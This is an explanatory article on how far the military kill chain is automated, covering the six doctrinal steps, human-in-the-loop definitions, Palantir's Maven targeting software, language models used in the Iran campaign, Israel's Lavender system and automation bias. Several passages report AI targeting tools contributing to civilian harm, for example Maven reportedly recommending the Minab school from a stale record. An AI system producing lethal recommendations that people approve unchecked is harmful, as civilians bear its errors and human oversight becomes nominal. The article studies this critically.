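# Whether the military kill chain can be fully automated, and what states and firms say against it

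## What the kill chain is, and what "fully automated" could mean

The kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. The US armed forces count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People used to do nearly all of this work, with machines to help them see and shoot. Software now does a good part of it. It picks objects out of surveillance images, follows them, ranks them as targets and suggests which weapon to use. A few weapons have completed an attack with no person approving the strike. But many officials and company executives say they do not want the chain fully automated. Whether to believe them depends partly on what "fully automated" means, and people often confuse its two meanings.

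### Where the term comes from

In October 1996 Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would "become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. The line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Mike Benitez, a US officer writing in War on the Rocks in 2017, instead traces the six-step chain to Gen. John Jumper in the late 1990s. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Kill chain* does the same, and also describes an older sequence of find, fix, fight and finish. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Jumper, as head of Air Combat Command, wanted the slogan to be the service's "bumper sticker". By 2003, when Air & Space Forces Magazine published *Compressing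 the Kill Chain*, "kill chain" was the everyday name for the six steps.

Mobile missile launchers were the problem behind all this. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi crews drove their Scud launchers out of hiding, fired and left before aircraft could reach them. According to *Time-Critical Targeting* (Marzolf, 2004), the US-led coalition flew more than 4,700 sorties against the launchers, and postwar intelligence found no proof that it had destroyed any. Target approval also caused delays. In the Kosovo war of 1999, with more than a dozen governments voting on targets, it took an average of 14 days per target. For urgent targets, the Air Force could sometimes decide on a strike within 12 minutes of getting a new reconnaissance image, but Jumper wanted "single-digit minutes" between the order to look for a target and bombs hitting it.

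### The six steps, with people at every one

Suppose a truck carrying a missile leaves a shed and drives to a clearing, which it will leave in fifteen minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out the inputs and outputs of each step of an attack on such a target. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, issued in 2021, adds detail on who holds the authority.

*Find* starts from the commander's priorities, a forecast of where targets are likely to appear, and a plan for where to point the sensors. Senior officers set the priorities, and intelligence analysts search for targets. In this example, an analyst watching drone video notices a long vehicle leaving a shed and judges it worth attention. This step produces only a potential target. The analyst could also have discarded it, put it on the no-strike list (things the force may not attack) or kept watching.

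The *fix* step combines that nomination with data from other sensors to produce a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. Analysts make the identification. If they need a second aircraft to look, staff in the air operations centre (the headquarters that runs the air campaign) can often divert one themselves, though the air commander may have to decide. By the end of this step, analysts have identified the long vehicle as a launcher rather than a fuel tanker, and the staff know they have perhaps twelve minutes left.

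*Track* means keeping sight of the target. This step starts with an identified target at a known position and produces an unbroken record of its movements. Sensor operators do the tracking and choose which sensor takes over when another loses its view. If they lose the truck behind a ridge, they have to fix it again and possibly find it again. Tracking continues through the strike until someone has determined its effect.

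The *target* step includes the decision to attack, which its name doesn't make clear. Staff check whether striking the located launcher would comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, compare the available aircraft and weapons, and recommend an option. A commander then decides whether to approve it. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, holds this authority and can delegate it to the air commander, who can delegate it further, for instance to the chief of the combat operations division. Some sensitive targets need approval from someone above the joint force commander. This can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

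*Engage* carries out the decision. Its inputs are the approval and the chosen weapon, and its outputs are an order and a strike. The pilot or weapon operator must receive and understand the order, and checks that the target is hostile continue during the attack in case something has changed. A crew that sees a bus pull up beside the launcher can therefore still affect the outcome, even though the main decision came earlier.

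*Assess* begins once the weapon has hit or missed. Analysts study the images, make a first estimate of the damage and, if necessary, recommend another strike. This can be difficult. After the Kosovo war, experts had to visit the sites to fully count the destroyed Serb vehicles, because some of the apparent vehicles were decoys and Serb forces had dragged away some of the real wrecks.

In practice the steps overlap. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. A Predator drone with a crew on the ground could do that two decades ago, so putting every step on one platform does not by itself automate the sequence.

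### Why the count depends on the list

Other writers and armed forces divide the process differently. NATO (2016) adds an "exploit" step. Marzolf uses four parts (surveillance and command, shooter, weapon, damage assessment), and The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) has five. The US Army's targeting manual covers the familiar six steps in one appendix and find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate in another.

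Two more lists matter for claims about AI, because both happen to have six steps as well. One, used in studies of US Army targeting, runs identify, locate, filter for lawful targets, prioritise, assign to a firing unit, fire. The other comes from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a joint project of July 2026. The three line up only roughly:

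| US doctrine | Studies of US Army targeting | Airwars and AI Now |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Identify | Sensing |
| Fix | Locate | Identification |
| Track | (no separate step) | Surveillance |
| Target | Filter, prioritise, assign | Target selection |
| Engage | Fire | Strike |
| Assess | (none) | Assessment |

In *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, the newsletter writer chorrocks uses the Army list and counts four of six steps as automated: AI identifies, locates, prioritises and assigns, while people filter for legality and authorise the shot. On the US doctrinal list, the same software used for the same strike automates only two and a half of six steps. "Find" and "fix" are automated. "Target" is half automated, because the software ranks the launcher and picks a weapon to use against it, while a person checks whether the strike is lawful. "Engage" is still human.

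Conversely, an armed force that automated its tracking and damage assessment would have automated two steps on the doctrinal list but none on the Army list, which includes neither. On either list, some steps also matter more than others. Software could take over five of the six doctrinal steps and leave the decision to attack with a commander, or take over only the approval within "target" and take that decision away from the commander. Counting automated steps also ignores how they affect one another. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes the chain as several algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If the software in the find step mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, every later step relies on that mistake.

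### The launcher again, with machines taking over

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the find, fix, track and assess steps as heavy on surveillance, and the target and engage steps as heavy on labour and decisions. Surveillance is the natural place to start automating. An image-recognition program flags a truck in the video, so no analyst has to be watching at that moment. A second program matches the image against radar and radio intercepts and computes coordinates. A third keeps cameras on the truck and passes the tracking from one sensor to the next.

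In the target step, which comes next, software checks the coordinates against the no-strike list, estimates civilian harm, ranks the launcher above two other targets and proposes the nearest armed aircraft. A program that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire is a decision support system; the US military's Maven is a well-known example. EGIC's 2026 analysis, *A Remodelled War at Scale*, links AI to the whole chain, including large language models that generate and prioritise target lists. Its example for the strike, however, is precision-guided munitions, which automate the flight to a target that has already been chosen, whether by a person or by software.

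Automation is partial when machines perform some or most of the steps and a person approves each attack. It ranges from a single image filter to a system that leaves a person only the decision to approve the strike. As early as 2000, Jumper imagined a program that would work out which aircraft and weapons to send, and how and when, with about 90% certainty, and then prompt the planner, "Do you want to do this or not?"

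One way to remove the question is to let the command software send its order straight to the aircraft whenever its confidence passes a set level. Another is to put the whole sequence inside the weapon, which is attractive for hunting launchers. As Maj. Gen. Daniel Leaf observed in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2003, no data link can produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. Marzolf's answer was to send small munitions ahead to circle over the areas where intelligence expected launchers to appear. They would carry software that recognises targets automatically, and would strike soon after a launcher emerged.

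A single engagement is fully automated if, after a person launches or activates the weapon, machines complete every remaining step and no one approves the particular target. A munition that dives on a truck without anyone confirming the target is one example. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman describes another, a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. The definition does not require AI or even a computer, so a landmine also meets it.

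People have still made many of the decisions behind the munition over the valley, though. A government chose to fight, a commander made missile launchers a priority and set the rules of engagement, and someone chose the place and time. In US doctrine, the six-step chain sits inside the fifth of six phases of a larger targeting cycle. In the earlier phases, commanders and their staffs set objectives, develop and vet targets, compare weapons and assign forces, and the joint force commander approves a prioritised list of targets. If the whole process were fully automated, machines would do all of this too, including deciding whether, where and against whom to use force, and no person would authorise it at any level. Such a system would analyse satellite images, conclude that a neighbouring state was about to attack, decide to destroy its launchers, choose the valley and release the munitions.

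So the munition over the valley is fully automated in one sense but not the other. A general who says humans decided to use force there and a critic who says the weapon killed on its own can both be right. The general's point is stronger when the human decision is more specific. Sending one munition over one valley for twenty minutes, when analysts expect only a launcher there, is close to choosing a target. Authorising hundreds of them to patrol a border for a month is closer to setting a policy, even though each engagement is fully automated in both cases.

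By definition, a kill chain is only partly automated if an officer approves each strike, even when machines have shaped nearly everything that officer sees. Software might direct the sensors, rank launchers as the top priority, draft the plan and present one strike after another for approval. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on parts of the chain before and after anyone aims a weapon. The article raises the possibility that in future the weapon will not be the main site of autonomy.

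### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms, based on the "loop", meaning a cycle of decision. Human Rights Watch gave the usual definitions for weapons in 2012, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes them before arguing that the US military should drop the idea of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and attacks under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and attacks without any human input. In the valley example, an officer must press "approve" before the munition dives in the first case, an officer watches the video with an abort button in the second, and nobody is involved in the third.

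Only the first of these is partial automation. The officer with the abort button can stop a strike but has not approved it, so the engagement is fully automated with or without that officer. The Pentagon's categories in Directive 3000.09 roughly correspond to "in the loop" and "on the loop".

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that whether a human is in the loop depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just the car's control of its speed and distance. Drone "wingmen", which are to fly beside a piloted fighter and follow its pilot's instructions, raise the same difficulty. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop. James Baker, whom DiNapoli also cites, holds that a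 human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. By that definition even a landmine has a human in the loop, so the phrase can't distinguish one weapon from another. In the example of the munition over the valley, the human is out of the loop for the dive but in the loop for the mission as a whole. The objection loses much of its force once a speaker specifies whether the human approves the particular truck or only the valley.

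One cannot always tell from the hardware whether a weapon counts as autonomous. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US weapons company Anduril can carry out an entire mission by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts a human in the loop. Some weapons that could act alone therefore count as semi-autonomous only because of the rules armed forces set for their use, and a commander could change those rules without buying a new weapon.

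## What targeting software does before a person approves a strike

Most of the work of an air strike comes before anyone releases a weapon, and US forces now do much of it in one program, the Maven Smart System. Maven is a decision support system, so it does not fire weapons itself. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, built it on its own software platform. The US military uses it in every regional command (Bloomberg, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A Pentagon official told a conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

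### How a video filter became a targeting system

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the system, began in 2017 with a narrower job. Analysts could not keep up with the drone video they had to watch, and the project's engineers expected that image-recognition models could search it and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching the video, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, submitted to a House subcommittee. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that in 2022 a single analyst would have needed 85 years to go through one day's images from the satellites of one commercial company, Maxar. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested,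 and Palantir took its place. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project until late 2021, according to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's book about it.

The models worked, but they automated only part of the find step. According to Stanley, everything after a detection still went through PowerPoint slides, and analysts had to turn between eight unconnected screens. Cukor has said that analysts spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest assembling data. So the project put engineers inside military units to study how people there made decisions and build tools to suit.

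Much of this work happened at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose troops deploy at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on interviews with people involved and on an exercise that the researchers watched in June 2023. The exercise was part of a series called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers rehearse an attack from the first search to the shot, starting with simulations and finishing with live fire at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles based on the results of the exercises. For example, when soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse in changing weather, they worked with the developers to improve it.

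Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps, with Maven and about 20 staff, could match the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war of 2003. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely thought to be the most efficient in US military history.

This is good evidence of a large saving in labour, but it doesn't measure the saving precisely, because the 2003 cell was fighting a war while the corps was firing at practice targets. The count of 20 also excludes the people who developed the software, which involved at least 21 companies. Because Maven was in operational use, Probasco judged the details of how the Army applied it unsuitable for publication, so it is hard for an outsider to tell what "performance" covered.

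Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, quotes a different wording from the same study, in which the system and soldiers help "a commander" process the 1,000 decisions. A commander who had to handle all of them alone would have 3.6 seconds for each, and could only rely on checks that other people or software had already made.

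None of these numbers measures accuracy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose when US forces introduced AI to their targeting, and the investigation found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The rise alone doesn't prove that AI caused the harm, but it is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is also more careful.

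### From sensor data to an order

Suppose again that a truck carrying a missile leaves a shed. Maven first has to gather what US forces know about the area onto one map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Many of the sensors use data formats that don't easily work together, which is why analysts once had to carry printouts from one terminal to another. People still decide where to send the drones, and users choose which algorithms to run on the data.

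Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. The truck gets a box and a label. An analyst has to review the label and confirm or reject it, which takes little time because the image and the controls are on the same screen. Some simpler tasks, such as counting the vehicles in a picture, need hardly any human work.

After a detection is confirmed, the next step is to nominate it as a target, which Stanley demonstrated at a Palantir conference in March 2026. According to an unofficial summary on the website Flecto, one click nominates the vehicle to a "target board", where staff can follow each target from planning to completion. Maven can also propose and rank targets. In the war with Iran, it suggested hundreds with precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report that The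 Decoder summarises. Staff decide which suggestions to pursue, and the commander's priorities determine what counts as important.

The software then helps the user choose a weapon. A recommendation algorithm finds and ranks the aircraft and other units that could attack the truck, and the user compares how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need. Maven also drafts courses of action that specify the direction of attack and the munitions, according to a talk by Stanley described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Guardian reported, according to The Decoder, that the software factors in each weapon's stock and its past performance against similar targets. The user then picks an option.

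The Guardian also reported that the software uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, includes legality among the things the Pentagon reportedly uses AI to assess in Iran. People are usually said to keep two tasks, filtering out unlawful targets and authorising the shot, and this use of AI affects the first. A military lawyer who reads a program's assessment before giving an opinion is still doing the legal review, but part of that review is now checking the program's output.

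The request then goes up the chain of command. As Probasco describes it, Maven passes the request from the intelligence analysts to the officers who choose targets, and then to the firing unit. Without the software, staff had to seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand, which created more chances for error. After approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects through drone or satellite feeds. Analysts still judge the damage, and Maven stores their assessments.

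A person can stop the attack at any of these points. The main change is that Maven makes the first proposal, and the analyst's job is mostly to accept, correct or reject it. Without Maven, the analyst had to find the truck and then persuade others that it was worth attacking. CSIS maintains that this speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. It gives several figures for the speed, but no error rates to support the claim about rigour and judgement.

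### What language models added

An image-recognition model can identify a truck but not what the truck is doing there. Palantir added large language models for that kind of question through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The model inside Maven was Claude because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024.

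Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models and look for patterns over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible responses. An analyst who has found the launcher could ask where similar trucks went over the past week, and whether their movements look like preparation for an attack.

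Palantir's demonstrations follow the same pattern. In one that NDTV describes, the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst asks a chatbot about it. A 2023 demonstration, which illustrated capabilities Palantir was still planning, also shows the next stage, in which the assistant proposes courses of action and the analyst moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. Maven's language models are also used for routine tasks, such as answering questions about uploaded documents and helping staff check which intelligence they may share with allies.

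An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. It is hard to know how far to trust an estimate from one anonymous insider. The reports on Claude's use in Iran are vague. Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026) quotes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* "Target identification" could mean that Claude read intercepted messages and suggested a building to attack, or that an analyst had already chosen the building and asked Claude to summarise the file on it. Newspaper reports that software ranked targets and recommended weapons describe Maven as a whole, so Claude's share in those tasks is unclear.

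A theory about enemy intentions is also harder for an analyst to check than a yellow box around a truck. The analyst can check the box by looking at the truck, but the theory rests on thousands of detections, and reviewing a good number of them would take the time that the software was supposed to save.

### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The most specific official figure for Maven in combat comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines that power some of its data centres. In June 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the military relies on xAI's language model, Grok, and it attached a sworn declaration by Stanley. According to the declaration, quoted in the US Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), US forces used over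 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February. That is about one target every three minutes for four days.

It is doubtful how much Grok contributed to this. The lawyers wrote that Grok, working through Maven, had enabled the strikes. But eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes fuller wording, in which Stanley credited Maven with enabling the strikes and Grok with making operations more efficient. Reports from the first days of the war name Claude as the model inside Maven. CSIS, writing after the war began, also described Anthropic as the company that had powered Maven's language features until then, and said it was unclear whose models would come next. The government also had a motive to stress Grok's role, because it was arguing that a court should not cut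 off xAI's power supply.

The figure also doesn't show how many of the 2,000 targets US forces had planned to hit before the war. If most came from lists that commanders had already approved, Maven may have mainly assigned aircraft and kept the schedule. Finding 2,000 moving launchers in four days without such lists would be much harder to automate.

The pace of the strikes hints that US forces were working through a prepared list. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and Stanley told the conference in September that they hit 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If his 96 hours were the first four days of the war, which is not certain, the second, third and fourth days averaged only about 330. A prepared list could explain the drop after the first day, but so could an attacker's tendency to mass its aircraft for the opening attack.

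The number of rejected targets would be better evidence of the human role than the number of strikes is. If officers approved 2,000 of Maven's proposals and rejected 3,000, they were exercising judgement on a large scale. Only ten rejections would suggest that either the software was extremely good or the officers were not reviewing its proposals carefully. The Pentagon's public figures do not distinguish between these cases. They also omit how long each review took and how often a strike hit something other than what the approving officer believed was there.

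Claims about speed also need careful reading. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that synchronising targeting across Central Command's region took hours, down from weeks. Both claims can be true if the seconds refer to single tasks, such as matching a target to an aircraft, and the hours to coordinating the whole effort. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has also said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into ones that take seconds. In the same statement, quoted in a July 2026 CSET study, he promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

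### The automated strike

A person's final decision can be a very small part of a strike. In May 2026, Palantir representatives described to Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, what they called an automated strike. As Rozouvan reports in *Special Report*, a person approves the target, and the software then connects the sensor that found it to the weapon that will attack it. In one example, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet.

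This description comes from the seller, and Janes saw a demonstration in London, not combat. Still, a Palantir representative presented the automated strike as something "that works", and Janes understands that some European armed forces have got further than others in linking sensors to weapons automatically. The technique is also a modest extension of what Maven already does, since software that has the target's coordinates, a ranked list of aircraft and a data link to each needs little more to send the message.

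In Palantir's example, people only approve the strike and release the missile. Whether people also confirm labels, nominate targets or choose aircraft in Maven seems to depend on how the customer sets up the system. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told Janes that a human remains in the loop, but that each armed force can choose how far to automate its targeting, within the law. By her account, an armed force could have an analyst confirm every detection and an officer compare aircraft, or it could send the most confident detections straight to the target board and accept the software's first choice of aircraft.

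By design, people also decide on the war's objectives, the commander's priorities and the rules of engagement, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon describes Maven as making those decisions. But Palantir's documentation lists AI-enabled planning among Maven's basic capabilities, so software can help draft the plans that commanders consider.

Human approval of each target is less settled. Palantir and the Army include it in the workflow they describe, and US doctrine gives the decision to a commander, but the step could technically be removed. The pilot's role is harder to remove because someone in a crewed aircraft has to release the missile. That safeguard comes from the aircraft, not Maven. If Maven sent the same message to a munition already circling over the valley, the soldier's tap on the tablet would be the last human action before the munition hit the truck.

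## Whether approving a machine's target is a human decision

A kill chain still counts as only partly automated if software does everything until a soldier taps "approve". Critics object that such a chain can be fully automated in effect. If the soldier would approve any target the software recommended, removing the soldier would not change which targets the weapon hits. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", because people under the pressure of war approve recommendations without checking them.

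In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that an operator can keep full authority and still have little left to decide, because the software has already filtered and ranked the options and the pace leaves no time to think of others. An officer who sees three launchers on a list may choose sensibly among them and never ask whether to leave all three alone.

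An officer's approval is a decision only if the officer can reach a different answer when the software is wrong. That requires time, information that doesn't come from the software, the competence to judge both the target and the software, and the power to refuse without penalty. Suppose the software has labelled a fuel tanker as a launcher. An officer with three seconds can't study the image. An officer with an hour but only the label and coordinates has nothing to check them against. An officer who has the video, but doesn't know that the software confuses long vehicles in snow, may trust the label over a correct first impression. An officer who spots the mistake but expects a reprimand for delaying the strike may approve it anyway.

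### Seconds per target

The Pentagon has not published review times for Maven, so the figures of 72 seconds per decision for the Army's team of 20 and three minutes per target in Iran are outsiders' estimates based on the number of targets. The 72 seconds is based on a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, which began as a goal, though the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later described it as something Maven could already do, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). It also assumes that all 20 people do nothing but review targets and that only one person looks at each target. If only five of them reviewed targets, each would have 18 seconds per target. If all 20 did, but an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to look at every target in turn, each look could last 24 seconds.

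The figure for Iran, more exactly 2.9 minutes, is the interval between targets, not the time anyone spent reviewing one. Working around the clock, one officer could have spent an average of 2.9 minutes on each target, and ten officers dividing the targets could have spent 29. Officers may also have examined many of the targets in the months before the war. Calculating the most time reviewers could have spent on each target during those four days requires knowing how many there were, which the Pentagon hasn't said.

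### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify people as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. At one stage Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer, quoted by Airwars, described spending 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human" beyond stamping approval. Abraham reported that officers used the time mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the military relied on the list knowing that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong.

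The Israeli military disputes this. According to a summary by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the military confirmed that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, designed to help human analysts, not replace them. It called the figures in the report "baseless in fact".

If the 10 per cent error rate held across all 37,000 names on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that each target is male would catch the women among them but hardly any of the men. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take one person about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

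The officer's account also suggests that a lack of time was not the only problem. Even 90 targets a day at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. Other duties may have filled the rest of the day, in which case more time per target would help. But the officer may equally have seen no reason to look longer at names the military already treated as reliable, and then more time probably would not help.

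The Cove concludes that an armed force that takes target recommendations from software on this scale needs a written procedure for how a person exercises authority over them. This conclusion holds whichever side is right about the numbers. If Israel's procedure was adequate, as its military maintains, it was not documented well enough to withstand an independent review.

### Why people stop checking

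Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, even against contrary evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

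Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI advice in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly against its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A soldier who has just taken a short course on targeting software may be closest to the group with a little knowledge.

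Neither experiment tested officers approving real strikes. Officers have more training than students and far more reason to fear a mistake, but they work under greater pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says research on decision aids shows that automation bias gets worse when people have less time.

Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Annett and Giordano expect users to question a system less as it proves fast and consistent. After 99 correct recommendations in a row, a reviewer is more likely to skim the next one, which may be wrong.

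### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other reports, including Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, put the number at 175 or more.

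The New York Times reported in March, according to Gizmodo, that a preliminary US military inquiry would probably attribute the strike to outdated targeting information. In May, Central Command's Adm. Brad Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late October.

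In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. The White House rejected the findings. The mission's conclusion that the building was targeted is compatible with the American explanation, since whoever chose it could have believed it was a military building.

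No official finding has established what part AI played in the school strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said people were at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a later, more complicated account from Bloomberg. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes that AI helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision.

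The two accounts overlap. People had left a wrong entry in a database, and according to Bloomberg, Maven turned that entry into a recommendation. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently. But even if a person carefully approved the strike, that person may have had nothing to check the recommendation against. According to Semafor, public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who relied on the old records and didn't compare recent images with earlier ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military, and they would probably have approved the strike even with a whole day to review the same records.

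US forces missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, so the military already had the information. Specialists in civilian harm might have offered a second opinion, but Bloomberg also reported that they had not assessed the site, and it linked their absence to staff cuts.

Investigators can also struggle to find out afterwards whether software was involved. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said image-recognition software had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about it, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those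 the technology officer had described. An armed force that doesn't record which recommendations came from software can't work out how often its officers overrule them.

### Competence and the freedom to refuse

A competent reviewer has to know when the software tends to fail. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Maven has changed since then, so the numbers are probably out of date, but the drop in bad weather shows why its overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one image. ARI also recounts that Maven was trained mostly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use in Ukraine until satellite images of Ukraine were added to its training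 data.

The Cove imagines a commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 in the morning from an allied country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. The score is useful only if the commander knows how often the model is right when it gives that score in similar conditions. The commander has also never met the people who prepared the target, and spends part of the 90 seconds asking whether Australian or allied standards apply.

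A control that requires human approval before a weapon fires can fail if the operator misunderstands it or forgets how it works. In the Iraq war of 2003, after a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army ordered crews to keep launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparatory step. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired and destroyed another friendly aircraft. According to ARI, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

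Human checks on a machine's output sometimes work. Khlaaf describes a case from an Associated Press investigation in which the Israeli military used AI to translate intercepted Arabic conversations. The software confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the error. A reviewer who could read the original Arabic would have had the competence and the independent information to notice it, but one who saw only the translation would have had neither.

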